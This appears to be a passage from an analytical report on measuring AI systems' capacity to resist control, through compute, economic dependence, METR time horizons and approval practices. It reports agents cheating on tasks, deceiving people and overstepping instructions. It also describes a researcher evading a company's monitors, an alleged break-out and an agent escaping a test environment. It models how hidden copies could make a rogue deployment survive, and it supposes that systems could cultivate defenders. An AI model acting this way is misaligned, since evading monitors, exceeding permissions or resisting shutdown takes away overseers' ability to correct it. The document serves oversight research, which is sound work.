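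Even honest companies can report different losses for equally good predictions, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to −120. A company that splits the passage into 130 tokens reports a loss of 0.92, and one that splits it into 160 reports 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would largely fix this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. At present each company uses its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights.

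The third objection is that if companies agreed to stop improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to Kaplan's article, as quoted in The Rupture Brief. Rewarding results can teach a model to get them by exploiting loopholes. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted.

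The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki listed the neglect of later training as a weakness and asked for "other measurements" as well. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, because it would gain time and companies could add to it later. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that later training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher. If that is right, a limit on perplexity by itself would come too late to prevent the most important step. Kaplan's table is convincing evidence against using perplexity alone, but much weaker evidence against using it as one limit among several.

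Neither version of the limit would distinguish A from B, because they run the same weights and so have the same perplexity. Anthropic's preferred set of indicators, which oaoage describes, comes closer to measuring resistance, since it includes how well models evade monitoring alongside general capability and the speed-up of AI research. But a laboratory test of evasion would also give A and B the same score, even though they have different monitors with different amounts of time to react.

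### Surplus compute

Surplus compute is what remains of a company's hardware after it has served its customers. It is the nearest thing to a net measure, and resembles surplus domestic product, which deducts a population's subsistence from national output:

Surplus compute = running compute − compute needed to serve customers

Suppose A's customers need 85,000 of its 100,000 chips at midday and 60,000 at night, leaving a surplus of 15,000 at midday and 40,000 at night. Customers would notice within minutes if agents diverted the chips serving them, but a long research job could run for days before anyone looked at the results. Agents that wanted to divert computing unnoticed would therefore do better to take it from the surplus.

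The company can use the same surplus to run more monitors, so a larger surplus doesn't necessarily favour the agents. Pausing development can also increase the surplus. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a closed test environment. Such a pause leaves the chips in place, and how much safer it makes the company depends partly on what the chips are used for next.

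Companies have published little that would let outsiders calculate a surplus. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three measurements that the company has begun to share, including compute allocation, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. Such records are valuable, but they show what staff assigned the chips to do. If an agent working on a research project secretly used a tenth of its compute for something else, the records would still list all of it under research.

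A also ranks ahead of B on surplus compute. B has no paying customers, so all 200 of its chips could be surplus, but A still has 75 to 200 times as many surplus chips, depending on the time of day. B moves ahead only if one also deducts the chips that the owners can quickly take back.

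## AI's share of the economy

Measuring AI's power by its share of the economy counts Deployment A, which earns $20 billion a year, but leaves out Deployment B, which earns nothing. Ranking states' power by GDP makes some sense, because a state can tax its economy and spend the money on a navy. An AI system has no such claim on the "AI economy", most of which belongs to others.

### Four meanings of economic share

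The phrase can refer to at least four quantities:

- Spending on AI is what companies and governments pay for chips, data centres and AI services.
- AI revenue is what AI companies earn from their customers.
- AI's share of work is the part of the economy's tasks that AI systems carry out.
- AI-directed wealth is the money and property that AI systems can move without a person approving each transaction.

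Suppose a haulage company pays $1 million a year for AI agents that plan its routes and buy its fuel. Spending on AI and AI revenue both rise by $1 million. If the agents do what 12 of the company's 400 staff used to do, AI's share of its work is 3%. The agents buy $30 million of fuel a year, but a manager must approve the largest orders, which total $6 million, so the agents direct the other $24 million without approval.

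The haulage company decides whether to spend the $1 million, and the AI company's managers decide what to do with it afterwards. The agents receive none of it, and doing 3% of the work doesn't give them any money either. They could try to divert some of the $24 million to rent servers, but they would have to disguise the rent as fuel spending, and the haulage company could cancel their payment card.

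AI-directed wealth is therefore the closest of the four to a resource for resisting control, but it has the fewest figures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests tracking "the scale of unsupervised AI spending" and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. It also proposes that statisticians report AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. That would have other uses, but it would not show who controls the money.

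### What AI systems can own

American and European law treats software as property, so an AI system can't hold a bank account or sign a lease in its own name. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. An AI system also can't own what it makes, because American courts have refused to accept one as the inventor on a patent or the author of a copyrighted work.

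There may be ways around this. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that put software in charge, and then resign as its last member. The company would own the assets, and the software would control them. Courts probably wouldn't accept this arrangement once they noticed it.

It is simpler for an AI system to control money than to own it. Any person or program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. The agents in the haulage company own nothing, but they can spend $24 million. Kulveit and colleagues propose restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, which would stop the systems from openly building up a fortune but would not stop them from controlling a company's fuel budget.

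### What data centres add to GDP

Most published figures measure spending. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the boom could need 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with a growing share coming from debt. The exact level is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the usual proxy, capital spending by the big cloud companies, includes projects unrelated to AI, and that the companies' growing use of leased data centres makes that measure harder to interpret.

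Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how much the boom had added to GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, data center spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Imports explain most of the gap, because an imported chip adds to investment in the GDP figures and then drops out again as an import. Furman assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra spending:

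1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%

The model also allows for side effects such as higher interest rates, and its result is still close to this simple product. Adding the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman stresses that this is only one model. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) applied a different method to the first three quarters of 2025 and also found that AI investment added much less to growth than to demand.

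Neither figure measures what AI can do, and Furman deliberately excludes productivity gains. If imports had made up 25% of the spending instead of 75%, the direct contribution to GDP would have been about 1%, three times as large, with the same chips running the same models. A data centre also adds to GDP during construction, before it can run any models.

### More code, but not much more software

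AI's share of work seems more relevant, because a system that does a job could do it badly or stop doing it. But the share depends heavily on which stage of the work is measured. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers saved 40% more code changes with tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The gains were much smaller at later stages. Developers with AI tools started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches.

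In the table, AI's share is the whole increase in output and none of the original output. This is a rough assumption, since the tools must also have taken over some of the earlier work.

| What one counts | Without AI | With AI | AI's share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to code | 100 | 280 | 64% |
| Projects | 100 | 150 | 33% |
| Releases | 100 | 130 | 23% |

The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Measured by total use, AI's contribution would be close to zero.

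Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. As long as a person has to approve each release and can block it, agents that write 64% of the changes may be no harder to stop than agents that write 10%. If companies let AI approve the releases too, growth in output might catch up with growth in code, but companies would lose that human check.

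AI probably still does only a small share of the work across the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI companies now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Most of the analysis was done in June 2026, so adoption has probably risen since.

### The best case for economic share

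A better argument for measuring AI's share of the economy applies even if AI systems own and spend nothing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably satisfied. That reason is weaker for a government funded by oil, and might also be weaker for one funded by taxes on AI companies. As companies and governments need people less, people lose influence over both.

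Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humanity's influence in general. Applied to the narrower matter of switching AI off, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies that hand work to AI outcompete those that don't, so AI's share of work rises.
2. As it rises, people lose the skills, staff and suppliers they would need to do the work without AI.
3. Switching AI off therefore becomes more expensive.
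4. The more expensive it is, the less willing people are to do it, even when they have good reason.
5. AI's share of the economy therefore indicates how far human oversight has weakened.

This would be a passive loss of control.

Premise 1 is plausible. AI is cheaper to copy than a trained worker, and employers don't owe payroll taxes on it or have to pay it a minimum wage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people working alone will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. AI's share still rises if these teams take over work, but it will be hard to say how much of that work the AI did.

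Premise 2 could come true sooner than one would expect from the economic figures. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which students stop learning a trade and companies stop teaching it because they expect AI to take it over. A country could then run short of translators while humans were still doing most of the translation.

Premise 3 depends on what companies keep in reserve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still find stopping it very hard because it has no replacement. Independent fallback systems, staff who remember how to do the work, and a rehearsed handover all make stopping easier. Two banks that give AI the same share of their work could therefore differ greatly in how hard it would be for them to stop using it.

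Premise 4 is about willingness and echoes Mack's account of small wars. A company's board could lose patience with a shutdown that was ruining the company, especially if the only reason for the shutdown was a vague suspicion.

Premise 5 is the weakest part of the argument, because a large share doesn't necessarily mean heavy dependence. Economists who study trade have dealt with the same problem.

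### Hirschman on unequal dependence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman used the term "influence effect" for the pressure a country can put on others through trade. As Eichengreen explains, a dominant state could arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partner more than itself, as Germany did in south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for only 1% or 2% of Germany's. If the trade stopped, German importers would have to find tobacco elsewhere, while Bulgaria would lose most of its export earnings.

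The volume of trade between two countries is the same for both, so it can't show which of them has the influence. Influence depends on how badly each country needs the trade and how soon it could find another partner. Ernest Liu at Princeton and David Yang at Harvard recently tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest (Harvard, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025).

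Applied to AI, this supports premises 3 and 4, since people who can't replace a service are easier to pressure. But it also raises the question of who could apply the pressure. Germany's government could stop buying from Bulgaria, and the company that runs an AI service can usually withdraw it. Stead and Hobbs warn in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that a person, company or government that controls indispensable AI infrastructure could use that position to dictate terms and resist regulation.

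An AI system would have this influence itself only if it could withhold the service and keep running afterwards. Its dependence on other people for power and chips makes that harder.

### Replies to Gradual Disempowerment

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, makes a related objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI did all the work, people would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, chips and land. Income would go to these owners, and capable AI systems could invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson concludes that the more likely danger is a small group of people with enormous power. He guesses that a scenario in which every human loses power, even though developers have solved alignment, is a tenth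 as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong reply about income. It means that economic share mostly measures the power of AI's owners, who can be the people an attempt at control has to overcome. The reply is less convincing if ownership stops bringing control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, that power went to other people, which is closer to what Davidson expects.

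Davidson also argues that gradual problems leave time to respond. That is true as long as responding stays practical, but under premises 2 and 3, it does not. A company that notices its dependence while its old staff are still around can reverse course in weeks, but ten years later it may have to train people from scratch.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the sociological objection that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas Jedlička argues that in reality people would notice, organise and fight back. If so, a rising AI share of the economy could make switching AI off more expensive but also make more people want to do it. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, and the answer could differ between countries.

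### Two models that went away and came back

On June 12, 2026, the US government banned all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on June 30 and access began to return on July 1.

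The episode shows that one order could take a leading company's best models away from all its customers, however much the models were worth to the economy. But it is weak evidence about how much the economy depended on them. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few customers could have built anything important on it, and they could go back to older models or switch to a competitor. It is also unclear whether customers' complaints contributed to the models' return. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) attributes the return to a national security review by the Commerce Department and Anthropic's work with the government.

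The episode also did not test whether AI systems could resist. The order restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to delete the weights. Anthropic did all the negotiating, and there is no sign that the models tried to affect the result.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to its warm manner. OpenAI backed down within days, without any government involvement, and brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

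This looks more like a failed shutdown, but OpenAI was simplifying its product line and had no pressing reason to insist. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite renewed protests from users. They had delayed the removal by six months, which puts them on the lowest rung of the ladder of resistance. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o itself did nothing to bring this about, but users defended it because of the manner OpenAI had trained into it. A system that was trying to survive could cultivate such defenders on purpose.

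Economic share would not have predicted either outcome. GPT-4o's users had a newer and generally more capable model available at no extra cost, but many didn't see it as a replacement. Jedlička lists attachment and reactance, the tendency to want something more because someone has taken it away, among the social mechanisms that forecasts of AI's future tend to leave out.

### The cost and time of replacing a service

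A better quantity than economic share is what it would cost people to do without a particular AI service, and for how long. A rough formula is:

Cost of switching off = daily loss × (1 − share a fallback covers) × days to replace + price of the replacement

Here are two invented services:

| | Service that writes advertisements | Service that schedules a port's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $200 million | $2 million |
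| Daily loss without it | $1 million | $4 million |
| Share a fallback covers | None | Half |
| Days to replace | 2 | 45 |
| Price of the replacement | $1 million | $10 million |
| Cost of switching off | $3 million | $100 million |

The advertising service earns a hundred times as much, but the port would have far more trouble giving up its AI scheduler. Most of the difference comes from the 45 days people would need to take over the scheduling. If the port kept enough trained human schedulers to take over in two days, the cost would fall to $14 million.

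The answer also depends on how much AI people are trying to switch off. If a single model is switched off, a competitor's model can replace it quickly, as Anthropic's customers could have found in June. If a flaw affected every advanced model, only people could replace them, and the port's 45 days might become a year. AI's total share of work would then be informative, because it gives some idea of how many people would be needed. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for this case than for any one system.

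Replacement cost is an estimate of something that hasn't happened, and companies may exaggerate it to fend off regulators. It leaves out people's attachment to a system unless somebody puts a price on that too. It mainly affects whether people order a system stopped and stick to that decision. Once they have given the order, a system that is expensive to replace may be no harder to stop than any other.

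Deployment A's company, for example, would lose about $55 million in revenue for each day that A was off. If its customers together lost $100 million a day and needed three days to move to a competitor, they would lose $300 million in total. Managers might hesitate over losses that large, but they could still stop A within minutes of deciding to.

B has no revenue, but losing it could cost anywhere from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars. If B has access to the regional electricity operator's systems but does no work there, switching it off would cost nothing. If B balances supply and demand on the network, the engineers who used to do this have left, and training new ones would take 30 days, then power cuts costing $20 million a day would add up to $600 million, twice as much as switching off A. If the engineers are still there and can take over within an hour, the cost would be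 less than $1 million. The operator could find out whether its staff can take over by having them run the network without B for an afternoon.

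## How long and how freely AI systems act on their own

The cost of replacing an AI system affects whether anyone orders it stopped. What the system can do before the order arrives depends on its autonomy. People use "autonomy" to mean either ability, which is the length and difficulty of the tasks the system can finish without help, or permission, which is what it may do without a person's approval.

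An AI system's permission to act can far exceed its ability, or fall far short of it. In an experiment by the AI testing company Andon Labs, an AI system was allowed to run a shop in San Francisco, ordering the stock and scheduling the staff. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript about the testing organisation METR, recounts that the system ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom, listed them as merchandise, and scheduled the staff so badly that the shop closed for three days. By contrast, a model in a sealed test environment may finish software tasks that take a professional 20 hours, but it can't order anything from outside.

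How long a program runs unattended is separate from how much it can do. The Conficker worm has been running on some machines for more than a decade, although it can do little except spread.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

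METR first times people on the tasks it gives AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks it was using until May 2026, and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

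The agents then attempt every task six times, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is how long the task takes a person. A more capable model has a higher α. β is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

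OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the METR results that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on LessWrong. Those two points fix the whole curve. With t in minutes, α is about 4.01 and β about 0.565, which gives:

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
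| 8 hours | 26% |

On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is therefore an average across tasks. An agent that happened to need only tasks it always succeeds at would look very reliable.

Despite its name, a "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, judged by how long they take people. METR says explicitly that it is not how long an agent can act autonomously, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are probably too long, because the people METR hires come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee. Someone who already knew the software might do a "two-hour" task in much less time.

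### The November 2026 figures

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a new set of longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

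A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. METR (2026) had found a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than a threefold increase each year.

METR needed the longer tasks because models could already complete nearly all of the old ones. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

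The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those timings as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

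Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to regular, so this is a bigger problem for judging old models than current ones. But their data predate METR's longest tasks, and the relationship may be less regular for those.

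### What a time horizon leaves out

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a programmer, who can throw away the failures, but would be poorly suited to anything where one failure ends the attempt. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% chance of success, and extending its curve to 99% cuts that to about 30 seconds. A model with a 27-hour horizon and an equally steep curve would reach 99% only on tasks of about six minutes. These are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones, though it expects them to follow a similar upward trend.

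METR's standard tasks are also self-contained and have answers that a program can check. The November update added some that require judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. The six included the two models that ranked highest on Epoch's own capability index.

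The most serious omission in METR's time horizon, as a measure of capacity to resist control, is that its tasks have no opponent. Unlike a programming task, a security team responds while the agent works. It reads the logs, changes the passwords and learns from the agent's last mistake. The time horizon also ignores how quickly the agent works. If two models can each complete a task that takes a person eight hours, METR gives them the same credit even if one needs 20 minutes and the other needs three hours. But if their owner cuts them off after half an hour, only the faster one will have finished.

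The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that people who fear an AI catastrophe have used METR's chart as evidence that one is near, although the chart doesn't measure the likelihood of a takeover. A long horizon makes a system more dangerous if the other conditions are in place, but the chart can't show whether they are.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR also tried to assess resistance more directly. It examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment would withstand security measures. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information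 about how they used and monitored AI agents.

METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed given the safeguards). Means and opportunity together come close to the capacity to resist control, while motive corresponds to the inclination to do so.

The evidence on agents' capabilities came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own experience, among other sources. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which a METR researcher wrote down 32 strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, half of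 them effective and half not. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling the two apart. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, it was told to use a particular AI model through an account that had no credit left, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that. 80,000 Hours thinks behaviour like this points to the most likely motive for a rogue deployment, because an agent that is running out of computing power could take more to complete its task. This motive is very different from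 seeking power for its own sake, and outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a rogue model and got past its monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes. Monitoring written reasoning matters because the most advanced models could not do hard tasks without writing their reasoning out. He estimated that the company would catch a misaligned model within days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything significant. Some safeguards did not depend on monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to the model weights. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Meta had none that 80,000 Hours knew of.

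METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. At Anthropic, this might have meant enough hardware to run about one copy of a leading model. But agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. On the ladder of resistance, they might have reached the stage of running unnoticed for a while, but not that of surviving a sustained response.

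METR's assessment is much more informative than any count of chips or copies, because it specifies the setting, the opponent and how hard the opponent would try. It is still expert judgement rather than a measured success rate. No one let a model loose to see how long it would last, and the best evidence on monitoring came from a person standing in for a model at a single company. METR also discloses what it conceded to get access. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

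The conclusion is also dated. It covers models from February and March 2026, and METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. California alleges that a break-out took place at OpenAI in July, well after METR had finished.

### Starting is easier than lasting

An agent that wants to start a rogue deployment needs to succeed once. To keep it going, the agent has to avoid a fatal mistake every day. If s is the chance that one attempt succeeds and c is the chance that people catch the deployment on a given day, then:

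Chance of starting within n attempts = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Chance of lasting d days = (1 − c)ᵈ

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of starting on each attempt (s) and a 5% chance of being noticed on each day it runs (c). With 50 independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of starting, but its chance of then lasting 50 days is only 8%. The agent will probably start eventually even though each attempt usually fails, and it will probably be noticed within a month even though it gets through any given day with 95% probability.

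The formulas overstate the agent's chances in some ways. Attempts by copies of one model are not independent, so 50 of them help less than the first formula implies. The daily risk is also unlikely to stay at 5% once somebody suspects a problem. If an investigation raised it to 50%, the chance of lasting another five days would be 3%. A larger deployment would also be harder to hide because it would use more electricity and cost more.

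Backups make survival more likely. If a deployment had 20 hidden copies, and each had an 8% chance of lasting 50 days, the chance that at least one lasted that long would be about 80%. This assumes that finding one copy doesn't help people find the others, but it usually would, since the copies would share methods and have to communicate. A surviving copy would still need somebody's hardware and electricity.

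An agent also needs different skills to start operating outside human control than to keep doing so. Agents do best when they can try something, see immediately whether it worked, and try again. 80,000 Hours explains that a rogue agent could not work this way, because it would have to get a long chain of things right while the company compared logs, billing records and network traffic, and a single inconsistency could expose it. METR found agents weakest at stealth and strategy, which this would require. A longer time horizon mostly reflects success on tasks with checkable answers, so it is probably a better indicator of an agent's chance of starting than of its chance of lasting.

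That gap could close. Customers would pay for agents that can plan, notice when a plan is failing and change it, so AI companies badly want to build them. The same skills would make an agent better at managing a shop and at keeping a rogue deployment running.

### What METR thought of Anthropic's assurances

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026 and covering the period up to July, sets out a chain of claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The first is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were. In the worst case, where a model is misaligned across the board and nobody knows, Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It rated the overall risk as low.

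In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

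The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. A company can maintain or improve good safeguards as its models get better, but it can't rely in the same way on the models' weaknesses, because it is working to remove them. It is hard to say when those weaknesses will disappear. The time horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, but nobody has a comparable curve for covert capabilities. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

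Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight", and their only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and these did not alter the conclusions.

### Permission on paper and in practice

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of the instruction files that configure agents, describes a continuum of permission from human-factors research. A system may suggest an action and wait for approval, act unless a person vetoes it, or act and tell the person afterwards. The study also distinguishes checkpoints that software enforces from those that exist only as instructions.

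An instruction to ask before deleting a file works only if the agent follows it. A system that is resisting control may not, so only enforced limits reduce its capacity to resist. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that what an agent is technically able to do often differs from what its user meant to allow. An assessment of capacity should be based on what the agent is technically able to do.

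There are few figures on how much agents do without approval in ordinary use. According to 80,000 Hours, most people who use agents at tech companies let them inherit the user's permissions and act without asking, though it gives no percentage. The practical reason is that a person managing 300 agents, each taking one action a minute, would have to approve five actions every second.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, and loosening the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but it gives less protection against an agent that would resist human control only when it was likely to succeed. Such an agent would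 build up an excellent record until then, and so be given more freedom to act without approval.

When people have to approve an agent's actions, they approve many that they shouldn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents proposed some actions that went beyond the task. Participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of 238 such actions, or 40%. Another group wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that later reached them as prompts. In the initial sample of 94 participants, the group with written rules also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall.

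The experiment used only seven overreaching actions, so these percentages don't transfer to a power company or a bank, but they fit with what practitioners report. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that the amount of oversight changed with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A rule that a person must approve every action therefore doesn't show how many bad actions are stopped. A company could measure this by adding harmless test requests that should be refused to the queue and counting how many its staff approve.

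### Deployments A and B by ability and permission

Deployments A and B run the same model, so they have the same time horizon, and improving METR's tasks or curve-fitting would not distinguish them.

The need for permission does distinguish A from B. A's agents need approval for every consequential act, while B's work for days without any. The amount of unchecked work distinguishes them less well, because the totals are fairly close. If people check on A's million instances every five minutes, the instances do about 83,000 hours of work between checks, while B's 2,000 instances do 144,000 hours in three days.

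But A's advantage depends on the quality of the approvals. If each of its instances asks for one approval an hour, and each decision takes 30 seconds, A's company needs more than 8,000 people deciding at any moment. The company would be tempted to approve requests in batches or leave most of them to software. If the reviewers then let through bad requests as often as the participants in the experiment did, A would have much more freedom than its rules are meant to give it, and B's lead would shrink.

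B's permission helps it most before anyone tries to stop it. Once the electricity operator revokes its account, B can't give itself new access to the grid. But B may already have spent three days starting extra copies or opening other accounts, and revoking the first account doesn't undo that. Permission therefore puts B ahead on the lower rungs, and how far ahead depends on what its agents could have set up since somebody last checked.

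METR's finding that agents could not survive a high-priority shutdown applies only loosely to B. METR assessed agents inside a single company that could investigate its own computers and give one order. B's owners would first have to agree that they had a problem, then search several networks at about the same time.

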